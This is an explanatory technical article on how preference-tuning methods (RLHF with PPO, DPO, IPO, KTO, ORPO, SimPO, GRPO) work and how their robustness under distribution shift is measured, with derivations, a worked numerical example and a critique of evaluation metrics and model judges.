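# DPO, IPO and reward-model RLHF under distribution shift

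## How the compared objectives train a model

Developers pre-train a chat model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous corpus, then fine-tune it so that its answers suit its users. Much of the fine-tuning relies on comparisons. Someone reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and an algorithm then changes the model to make answers like the marked one more probable. The best-known algorithms for this are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers usually run with proximal policy optimization (PPO), and direct preference optimization (DPO). Identity preference optimization (IPO) is closely related to DPO. All three learn from comparisons on a limited set of prompts, but people then use the model on prompts that may be quite different. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift.

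*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) is an early and much-copied example. It trained language models on human judgements of Reddit post summaries, then tested them on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with no further training. The models did well, though their summaries were about half as long as those from models trained on news. Because their training included no human comparisons of news summaries, their skill on news came either from earlier training or from something general in the Reddit judgements, such as a preference for summaries that keep the main point.

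How much of that carries over may depend on the algorithm used to train the model on the judgements. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, repeated the Reddit-to-news test for both DPO and PPO. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) repeated it for five objectives. The mathematics needed to understand their results is built from a few shared parts.

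### The shared parts

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. It generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. Researchers who work on preference training call the language model a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions.

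Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The trainer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the model to minimise $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ on them, so that it learns to give similar answers. Preference training needs a second answer to each prompt, with one of the two marked as preferred. The prompt and its two answers form a preference pair, in which the preferred answer is called chosen, $y_w$ (for "winner"), and the other rejected, $y_l$. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who wants help replying to a professor about a late assignment. The SFT data would hold one polite reply with an explanation and a new deadline. The preference data would add a worse reply, which tells the professor that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it.

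The trainer also keeps a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the SFT model, as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalises the model being trained for diverging from it. Sometimes no suitable SFT model exists. In their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues had preference pairs written by an unknown model, so they first fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on only the chosen answers and used the result as the reference policy.

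The last shared part is a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that each answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula above from an older idea in consumer choice research. Suppose a labeller perceives each answer's reward plus random noise and picks the answer with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the formula gives the exact probability of each choice.

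Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of zero between two answers means a 50–50 split in preferences. A gap of 1.39 means that 80% of people prefer the first answer, and a gap of 4.6 means that 99% do. No finite gap yields 100%, which is largely why IPO exists. The model also gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent preferences that run in a circle, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) treat replacing pairwise choices with single scores as an approximation that needs to be justified.

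### The reward model and PPO

RLHF takes the Bradley-Terry model literally and trains a network to estimate the scores. This reward model, $r_\phi$, often starts life as the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training loss is the negative log-probability that Bradley-Terry assigns to the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma(d_\phi)\big].$$

Here $d_\phi$ is the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, in this case over the preference pairs. The loss falls as the reward model scores chosen answers further above rejected ones.

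Next the trainer changes the language model itself, so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The average in the first term is over answers generated by the model in training, $\pi_\theta$. The second term is a penalty equal to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence multiplied by the coefficient β. The KL divergence is the average, over those same answers, of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it trained on, and without it the model being trained tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

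PPO approaches this maximum by trial and error. In each round, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the training code subtracts β times the log of the ratio of the model's probability for that answer to the reference policy's. A value network estimates the score to expect from each point in the answer. The update raises the probability of tokens where the result beat the estimate and lowers the probability of tokens where it fell short. PPO also clips the update, so that once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction since the round began, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. This keeps each round's change small.

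*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward-model RLHF requires holding four networks in memory at once, compared with two for DPO. Unlike DPO, though, it can train on prompts that no labeller has seen, because no step needs a human label once the reward model exists.

### Deriving DPO

DPO targets the same KL-penalised objective as reward-model RLHF, but without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derive its loss in four steps.

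**The best policy for a known reward.** Suppose someone handed over the reward function $r$. Define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Answers with a high reward gain probability, answers with a low reward lose it, and $Z(x)$, the normaliser, makes the total come to one. Take the logarithm of $\pi^*$, solve for $r$ and put the result into the objective. For any policy $\pi$ and a given prompt, the objective then equals

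$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is nonnegative and equals zero only when the two policies are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

A trainer cannot compute it directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Zeng and colleagues give the Llama 3 model's vocabulary size as 128,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{255}$ strings of 50 tokens.

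**The reward in terms of the policy.** Turned round, the same formula expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

**The normaliser cancels.** Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the identical term $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the subtraction removes it. What remains is β times a quantity that any trainer can compute:

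$$h(x, y_w, y_l) = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The margin is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability from the reference policy to the trained model, minus the same change for the rejected answer. An untrained copy of the reference policy has a margin of zero on every pair.

**The loss.** Bradley-Terry now says that people prefer $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(\beta h)$. Replace the optimal policy by the model in training, and ask for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. The result is the DPO loss:

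$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h)\big].$$

The DPO loss has the same logistic form as the reward-model loss, but it replaces the reward model's score with $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, called the implicit reward. This score can be computed for any answer from the trained model and the reference model, and several studies of unfamiliar data use it to compare DPO with a reward model on equal terms.

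The implicit reward omits $\beta \log Z(x)$, which varies by prompt, so implicit rewards are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards differing only by a prompt-dependent amount predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy, so the omission does not matter in theory.

In a gradient step on the loss, each pair pushes up the log-probability of its chosen answer and pushes down that of its rejected answer, with a strength proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. The push is strong when the model orders the pair wrongly, which makes the margin $h$ negative. It is weak, but never zero, when the model already orders the pair correctly by a wide margin.

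DPO and RLHF start from the same objective and share an optimum, so in theory PPO and DPO should produce the same model. Azar and colleagues extend this result to cases where people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided that some finite reward function fits the choices best. When PPO and DPO differ in practice, the cause must be something the equivalence ignores: limited data, networks that fit imperfectly, optimisers that stop early, or which answers appear in training. Distribution shift affects all of these factors.

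### Why IPO changes the loss

Azar and colleagues designed IPO in response to the requirement that the reward be finite. If everyone prefers one of two answers, Bradley-Terry can match that 100% preference only with an infinite reward gap. The formula for the optimal policy then gives the other answer probability zero whatever the value of β, so the penalty no longer holds the model near the reference policy. In the team's simulations with three possible answers and a consistent ranking among them, DPO ended up choosing the top answer with certainty at every penalty strength tested.

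Unanimous labels are common in preference datasets, even when people disagree. If 80% of people would prefer an answer, three independent labellers will all choose it about 51% of the time. With only one label per pair, every pair is unanimous, so the loss is computed as if people never disagreed.

Standard RLHF has the same weakness in principle, since its reward model uses the same logistic loss. Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is smaller there because real reward models underfit. Trainers regularise them, which keeps their scores too moderate to outweigh the KL penalty. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this source of regularisation, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also argues. Azar and colleagues concede that early stopping can partly replace it.

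IPO keeps the KL penalty and replaces the reward. In place of a Bradley-Terry score, each answer's reward is the probability that people prefer it to an answer drawn from μ, the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[p(y \succ y')\big] \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

A probability cannot exceed one, so the gain from pushing towards a preferred answer is bounded and the penalty always has some effect. The coefficient τ plays the same role as β in the RLHF objective. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly describes IPO as the original RLHF objective with a different reward. "Identity" means that the preference probability enters the objective unchanged. DPO and RLHF correspond to passing it through the function $\log(q/(1-q))$, which goes to infinity as $q$ approaches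 one.

The route to a usable loss resembles DPO's. The optimal policy again has a closed form and the normaliser again cancels, which leaves the condition that the margin between any two answers should equal the difference between their win probabilities against μ, divided by τ. Azar and colleagues turn this condition into a regression on single labels. Each pair enters twice, once in its labelled order with a target of $1/\tau$ and once reversed with a target of zero. Averaging the two squared errors gives, up to a constant,

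$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right].$$

The published version of the paper multiplies the squared term by τ, which rescales the loss without moving its minimum. IPO pushes the margin up when it is below $1/(2\tau)$ and down when it is above, whereas DPO never pushes the margin down on a pair whose labels all agree.

IPO's target is relative to the reference policy, so a model can reach zero loss on a pair of answers and still rank them wrongly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the IPO target for the model's own log-ratio is the reference policy's log-ratio plus a constant. Suppose the reference policy gives the rejected answer a log-probability 7 higher than the chosen one, and the constant is 5. A model that meets the target exactly still gives the rejected answer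 a log-probability 2 higher, which makes it about seven times as probable as the chosen one.

The win probabilities also depend on μ, the distribution from which the dataset's answers were sampled. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO's explicit solution to separate the effect of the sampled answers from the effect of the reference policy. If a weak model wrote the answers in the dataset, any decent answer beats nearly all of them, so IPO's targets barely distinguish a decent answer from an excellent one. If preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model and there is enough data, the DPO optimum does not depend on μ.

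### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy assigns equal probability to two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. Let β = 0.1, one of the values Rafailov and colleagues tried, and τ = 0.1. Let $p$ be the share of labels that favour A, and $h$ the margin of A over B.

The DPO loss on these labels is $-p \log \sigma(0.1h) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-0.1h)$. Its minimum lies where $\sigma(0.1h) = p$, so

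$$h = 10 \,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The IPO target is $1/(2 \times 0.1) = 5$ for labels that favour A and −5 for labels that favour B. Minimising $p(h-5)^2 + (1-p)(h+5)^2$ gives

$$h = 5\,(2p - 1).$$

| Share of labels for A | Margin under DPO (β = 0.1) | Margin under IPO (τ = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5 |

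When every label favours A, the DPO loss is 0.47 at a margin $h$ of 5 and 0.007 at a margin of 50. The loss always falls as $h$ grows, so gradient descent keeps raising $h$. The gradient shrinks, though, and at a margin of 50 it is about one seventy-fifth of its starting size. A real run therefore ends at a finite margin that depends on the run's length and the learning rate. β does not fix an end point for DPO, whereas IPO stops raising the margin at 5.

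At 80% agreement DPO does settle, at a margin of 13.9. The trained model is then about a million times more likely to write A than B, which is surprisingly confident given that one labeller in five prefers B. This happens because β is small, and DPO raises the labellers' odds of 4 to 1 to the power 1/β, which is 10 here. With β = 1 the model would write A four times as often as B, matching the labellers' split. IPO's margin of 3 corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1.

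Some of this gap arises because β and τ are set to the same number, although they weight the same penalty against rewards on different scales. A β of about 0.46 would bring DPO down to a margin of 3 at 80% agreement. But no value of β gives DPO a finite optimum at 100% agreement (the bottom row of the table), so tuning cannot remove that difference.

Thin data is a problem for IPO too. If 80% of people prefer A, the ideal target is 3, but with only one label in the dataset, IPO's target is 5 four times in five and −5 one time in five. The squared loss does, however, bound the error that a mislabelled pair pulls the model towards.

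### Four relatives

Later experiments compare these objectives with four others, two of which drop the reference policy.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) trains on single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, rather than on pairs. With $s = \beta\big(\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - z_0\big)$, where $z_0$ is the average KL divergence from the reference policy, the loss is $\lambda_D\,(1 - \sigma(s))$ for a desirable answer and $\lambda_U\,(1 - \sigma(-s))$ for an undesirable one. The trainer sets the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$. *KTO* (2024) presents this as maximising the usefulness of the model's answers, where usefulness is modelled on prospect theory, the psychology of how people weigh gains and losses.

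ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) folds SFT and preference training into one stage and uses no reference policy, as *ORPO* (2024) describes. The loss is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer plus a preference term,

$$-\log p_w \;-\; \lambda \log \frac{o_w}{o_w + o_l},$$

where $p_w$ is the model's probability for the chosen answer, and $o_w$ and $o_l$ are the odds, $p/(1-p)$, that the model gives the chosen and the rejected answer. The weight λ is the trainer's choice.

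SimPO (simple preference optimization) also drops the reference policy and uses the model's own log-probability per token as the reward, $\tfrac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $|y|$ is the answer's length. *MDPO* (2025) gives the full loss as $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - \gamma)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers and $\gamma$ is a target gap between them. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), SimPO aims to make the ranking of answers in training match their ranking by likelihood when the model generates text, whereas under DPO the two rankings often differ because DPO scores answers relative to the reference policy.

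*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method like PPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. Each answer's advantage is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$. The group average replaces PPO's value network, but GRPO keeps the clipped update and the KL penalty.

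### The model's own answers or a fixed set

The difference between these objectives that bears most directly on distribution shift is where the training answers come from. PPO and GRPO are on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it has just written. DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO are offline and use a dataset completed before training begins, which is why *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) classes DPO as a supervised procedure.

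| Objective | One training example | Reference policy in the loss | Separate reward model | Who writes the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | a prompt | yes | yes | the model, during training |
| GRPO | a prompt | yes | yes | the model, several per prompt |
| DPO | a preference pair | yes | no | fixed set |
| IPO | a preference pair | yes | no | fixed set |
| KTO | one answer, labelled desirable or not | yes | no | fixed set |
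| ORPO | a preference pair | no | no | fixed set |
| SimPO | a preference pair | no | no | fixed set |

Halfway through training, the Reddit summariser may start to favour a style of summary that appears in none of the labelled pairs, because each update alters weights that the model uses for every answer. No term in the DPO or IPO loss measures this change, because both losses are computed only on the labelled summaries. PPO trains on summaries that the model generates, so the new style appears in the next batch and the reward model scores it. Training then makes the style less common if the score is low, but more common if the reward model wrongly gives it a high score.

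Azar and colleagues classify the methods by their assumptions. RLHF relies on Bradley-Terry scores and on the reward model's ability to score answers unlike those in its training data. DPO relies only on the Bradley-Terry scores, and IPO relies on neither. A method with fewer assumptions may still perform poorly on unfamiliar prompts, because if it never evaluates new answers, it cannot correct them.

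An offline method can begin with a mismatch even without a change of domain. The derivation of DPO assumes that the reference policy generated the preference pairs, but Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO on Reddit comparisons whose summaries came from a different SFT model, trained in a similar way to their own. Trainers who download a public preference dataset usually have the same mismatch, and the model that generated the answers is often less similar to theirs than it was in that case.

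Whether DPO is offline or online depends more on the training routine than on the loss function. Xiao and colleagues review online versions, in which the trainer periodically has the model write new answers, collects labels for them and continues training with the same logistic loss. Most comparisons under distribution shift use the offline form, so "DPO" in their results generally means DPO trained on a fixed dataset.

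When the target domain is known in advance, PPO can train on unlabelled prompts from that domain, which offline methods cannot do. In the comparison by Rafailov and colleagues, PPO trained on extra Reddit posts without preference labels. A trainer who expects the model to summarise news could add unlabelled news articles in the same way. The reward model would then be scoring summaries of a kind that no labeller had compared, and the value of the extra prompts would depend entirely on how well its judgements of Reddit summaries transfer to news.

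## Kinds of distribution shift and how robustness is measured

A preference pair involves a user from some group, the prompt that user writes, two answers to it, and a labeller's choice between them. Any of these four can differ between the training data and the model's later use. Researchers call all of these differences "distribution shift", although a model can perform well under one and badly under another.

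### Four things that can change

Most published tests change the prompts, as when people give the Reddit summariser news articles. Besides the Reddit-to-news test, Karouzos and colleagues train on questions from the forum r/AskEngineers and test on r/AskCulinary, and train on requests about cybercrime and test on requests about violence and physical harm. For general instructions, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used one in-distribution (ID) test set, drawn from the same source as the training prompts, and several out-of-distribution (OOD) sets, a pattern that later work follows. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) reuse those sets in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They train on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions, and test on AlpacaEval, whose instructions come from elsewhere, and on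 Sequential Instructions, which makes AlpacaFarm's prompts harder. They also test on Reddit summaries, because summarisation makes up only about 0.7% of their training data.

A milder kind of shift keeps the topic but changes the wording. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, replace words in their test prompts with synonyms. A model that passes this test could still fail on a different topic, such as news.

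The answers can change while the prompts stay the same, as when an older, terser model wrote the labelled Reddit summaries. To isolate this shift, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs using the original labelling protocol, and the researchers measured how well their reward models ranked the answers in each pair. To test on new prompts, they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on CNN and Daily Mail summaries compared by the same labellers, which keeps the labellers' standards roughly constant.

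Preferences can change even when the prompts and answers stay the same. Reddit readers may like a summary with a joke in it, while a newspaper's editors may reject it. Jian and Yang simulate this by scoring answers with a blend of two reward functions, $\alpha r_1 + (1-\alpha) r_2$, and changing α for the test, which flips some of the labels.

Finally, the mix of users can change. If 90% of the summariser's users are hobbyists and 10% are lawyers, and its reward model ranks 85% of the hobbyists' pairs and 55% of the lawyers' pairs correctly, its average accuracy is 82%. If lawyers grow to half of all users, the average falls to 70%, even though the model's accuracy for each group is unchanged. Jian and Yang test this kind of shift by sorting their data into six clusters of similar texts and changing the clusters' shares. The clusters stand in for groups of users but may not match any real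 group.

Their framework covers shifts in groups, prompts and preferences but holds the answer pairs constant, on the grounds that an offline dataset fixes them. Lin and colleagues cover shifts in the answers but do not vary the mix of users. None of the four studies, by Karouzos, Janiak, Lin, and Jian and Yang, trained a model with IPO, so there are no IPO results yet for any of the test designs above.

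Tests on real data usually change several things at once. Moving from the engineering forum to the cooking forum changes the questions, the writers and the voters, who have their own idea of a good answer. In their broadest experiment, Lin and colleagues train on one of three preference datasets and test on five others, so the prompts, answers and labellers all differ. Such a test resembles real use more closely than a synonym swap does, but a drop in the score can't be traced to one cause.

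### How far the test data lies from the training data

Janiak and colleagues measure how similar each test set is to the SFT training prompts using embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. They average the embeddings of each test set's prompts, do the same for the training prompts, and take the cosine similarity of the two averages. The ID set scores 0.134, AlpacaEval 0.079 and the Reddit summaries 0.023. Sequential Instructions scores 0.150, higher than the ID set, because its tasks are harder versions of ID prompts, and embedding similarity reflects topic and wording but not difficulty. Averaging also hides spread, so two sets with the same average may cover quite different ranges of prompts.

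Theoretical guarantees require something closer to coverage. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives a guarantee for new prompts if the training prompts cover them well. It illustrates this condition by using principal component analysis to compress embeddings of prompts from UltraFeedback and two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, into a few dimensions. Overlap in a few dimensions is weak evidence of coverage, since the prompts may differ along the discarded dimensions.

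### Win rates and win-tie rates

The usual score for a trained model is its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, the judge is a language model, GPT-5-nano, which sees the two answers in random order. The reference is a human summary or, for the forums, the answer that users preferred.

A win rate depends heavily on the quality of the reference. When Karouzos and colleagues checked 200 synthetic pairs from their target domains, GPT-5-nano preferred Llama 3.3 70B's summary to the human one 96.5% of the time on news, and Llama's answer to the human one 97.5% of the time on the cooking forum. The references are therefore fairly easy to beat, and win rates near 100% don't distinguish well between good models.

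The standard that models are scored against can also differ between domains. For harmful requests in the source domain, Janiak and colleagues use as the reference whichever of two answers the dataset marks as safer and better. For their target domains, they had Llama 3.1 70B write the references and then corrected them by hand. A model's score may fall on the target sets partly because the references there are stronger. Llama 3.1 70B is also the judge, so on those sets it compares the trained models' answers with edited versions of its own.

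Janiak and colleagues report a win-tie rate, which counts a draw as a success:

$$\text{WTR} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}[\,Q(\text{model's answer}) \ge Q(\text{reference})\,]\big],$$

where $Q$ is the judge's assessment and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They chose it to reduce position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer for its place in the prompt. It may help, but their judging template always puts the reference first, so any bias towards the first answer applies to every comparison. Counting draws also changes the ranking of models. One that wins 10% of comparisons, draws 60% and loses 30% has a win-tie rate of 70%. Another that wins 45% and loses 55% has a win-tie rate of 45% but more than four times as many wins.

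Ties also make win rates hard to interpret when a judge compares two trained models directly. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that its method won between 21.9% and 32.5% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF on MT-Bench, which it uses as an OOD test. A method that wins 32.5% of comparisons did clearly better than its rival if the rival won 10% and the rest were ties, but clearly worse if the rival won 60%.

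Measuring safety requires both the false acceptance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Karouzos and colleagues use a single safety score, the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool does not flag, so a model that refused every request or wrote gibberish could score 100%.

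### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the score on the source domain minus the score on the target domain. Janiak and colleagues treat a small gap as a sign of robustness. Taken alone, it can point to the wrong model, as these invented win rates show:

| Model | Source domain | Target domain | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 38% | 2 |
| B | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| C | 65% | 60% | 5 |

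Model A has the smallest gap but is the worst choice for everybody, because it is poor in both domains. B and C serve the target users equally well, and B's gap is six times as large only because B gives better answers in the source domain. If a trainer improved C's Reddit summaries to match B's and left its news summaries unchanged, the gap would rise by 25 points and no user would be worse off.

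Both patterns occur in practice. On conciseness, Janiak and colleagues' KTO model falls from 43.0% on familiar prompts to 37.8% on AlpacaEval, a gap of about 5 points. Plain SFT has a larger gap of about 13 points, falling from 66.3% to 53.4%, but scores far higher than KTO on both sets. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B summarisers on Reddit preferences alone. Their DPO and PPO models reach similar win rates on news, 58.1% and 59.7%, but their gaps are 31.8 and −15.4 points respectively.

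The negative gap means that PPO scored higher on news than on Reddit. This result is excellent if a lower gap is better but middling if the ideal gap is zero, and Janiak and colleagues' description supports both readings.

Part of any gap may also come from differences between the domains rather than from preference training. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B won 45% of comparisons on Reddit and 16% on news, a gap of 29 points. OLMo 3 7B, a different base model, started with a gap of under 3 points on the same two test sets. A gap is therefore hard to interpret without the starting model's scores.

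Averaging across several qualities adds another problem, because positive and negative gaps cancel. Janiak and colleagues' SFT model looks almost perfectly robust on Reddit summaries, with an average gap of −0.001, but only because gains of 6.9 points in factuality and 5.9 in diversity offset a 12.5-point fall in conciseness. Even the gain in factuality is doubtful, because the gap subtracts one kind of measurement from another. On the source prompts a judge compares the answer with a reference, whereas on the Reddit summaries a separate classifier looks for claims that the post does not support.

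A study should therefore report the target-domain score beside the gap, and put the score first when the aim is to choose a model for that domain. The gap is still useful when two models do equally well on the target, because a large gap for one of them shows that it learned something on the source domain that did not carry over. It may be worth finding out what that was.

### Accuracy at ranking pairs

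Win rates measure the finished model's answers. To test the reward that trained it, researchers ask how often the reward agrees with held-out labels. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy over a set $S$ of preference pairs as

$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in S}\Big(\mathbb{1}[r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[r(x,y_w) = r(x,y_l)]\Big).$$

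A preference pair scores 1 if the chosen answer has the higher reward, ½ if the rewards are tied and 0 otherwise, so random guessing averages 50%. The same formula works for a reward model and for the implicit reward of a DPO or IPO model.

The highest accuracy a reward can reach on preference pairs is usually below 100% because labellers disagree. If 80% of people prefer the same answer in each pair and the dataset records one person's choice, a reward that always matched the majority would reach 80%. When labellers in the target domain agree with each other less than those in the source domain, accuracy falls even if the reward is just as good.

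Accuracy is also a poor guide to what a model will write. As in the earlier example, an IPO model can meet its target margin on a pair and still be more likely to write the rejected answer than the preferred one. The pair counts as a full success because the model's implicit reward ranks it correctly. Accuracy on a fixed set of test pairs can also miss answers that a reward model overrates and PPO makes more common, because the set may contain none of them.

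### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups in the test data. For the summariser with hobbyists and lawyers, it is 55% whatever the mix of users, which makes it a good measure for a developer who cannot predict who will use the model. It can also rank methods differently from average accuracy. With Qwen 2.5 0.5B as the base model and no shift in the data, Jian and Yang found that standard DPO ranked 86.9% of pairs correctly on average and 77.8% in its worst cluster. WDPO, a variant designed to resist shift, scored 84.9% on average and 84.1% in its worst cluster. With Llama 3.2 1B, standard DPO scored higher than WDPO on both measures.

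Worst-group accuracy depends on how researchers draw the groups, since a large group can hide poor accuracy on a minority within it. Small groups make the measure noisy. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in all six groups and each group has 100 test pairs. The lowest of the six measured accuracies will be about 75% on average, by chance. The model can thus appear to do worse on one group even though it is equally accurate on all of them.

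### Diversity scores

A model can raise its win rate by writing much the same safe answer every time, so several studies measure variety as well. Karouzos and colleagues sample 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and compute three scores:

- Syntactic diversity is the number of distinct word sequences, of one to five words, relative to the number expected in a text of that length.
- Semantic diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings.
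- Logical diversity uses a classifier that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The score is one minus the average of (probability of implication − probability of contradiction), so a value above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications.

Higher diversity is not always better. If 16 summaries of one article contradict each other, some of them are wrong, so Karouzos and colleagues regard low logical diversity as desirable in summaries. Diversity scores with the same name may also not be comparable across studies. For example, Janiak and colleagues changed the logical score to use only the probability of implication, weighted it by similarity, and averaged it with the other two scores.

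*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates diversity in the model's next-token predictions from diversity in its finished answers, and finds that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. A model can also repeat itself across prompts. None of Karouzos and colleagues' three scores measures this, because each compares answers to the same prompt. They found the repetition by searching for stock phrases. Their pseudo-labelled model used one template for about 10% of its news summaries, compared with about 0.2% of human references. The repetition did not lower the win rate, because GPT-5-nano was given one article's summaries at a time.

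### How far to trust a model judge

Human judges are slow and expensive, so nearly all of these scores rest on a language model's verdicts. Janiak and colleagues checked theirs against three expert annotators, who marked answers to 160 prompts from four systems, 1,920 comparisons in all. Each answer either lost to the reference or did at least as well. The judge matched the annotators as follows:

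| Quality | Agreement with human annotators |
| --- | --- |
| Factuality | 77.6% |
| Proactivity (offering a constructive alternative when refusing) | 84.8% |
| Conciseness | 63.2% |
| False acceptance of harmful requests | 98.4% |

Agreement of 63.2% is poor, because with two possible marks, coin-flipping would agree half the time. If the annotators are right and the judge errs equally often in both directions, with error rate $e$, a true score $p$ appears as $e + (1-2e)\,p$, and every difference between models is multiplied by $1 - 2e$. A true lead of 20 points would then appear as about 5 in conciseness, where agreement is 63.2%, and about 11 in factuality. Conciseness is also uncertain because one table in this study gives PPO a win-tie rate of 64.2% on familiar prompts, while the error rate in another table implies 30.6%.

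The 98.4% agreement may overstate how well the judge detects harm. The check covered Llama 3.1 70B, Command R+, Mistral NeMo and Mixtral 8×7B, all larger or more polished than the LLaMA-7B models that the study compares. If these four systems rarely gave harmful answers, a judge that never noticed harm would also agree with the annotators almost every time. Janiak and colleagues don't report how often the annotators found harm, and the LLaMA-7B models gave harmful answers at rates from near zero to over 90%.

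As judges, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini agreed with each other on safety in at least 97.5% of cases, on factuality in 61% to 84%, and on conciseness in 35% to 65%. A ranking by conciseness may well depend on which judge a researcher picks.

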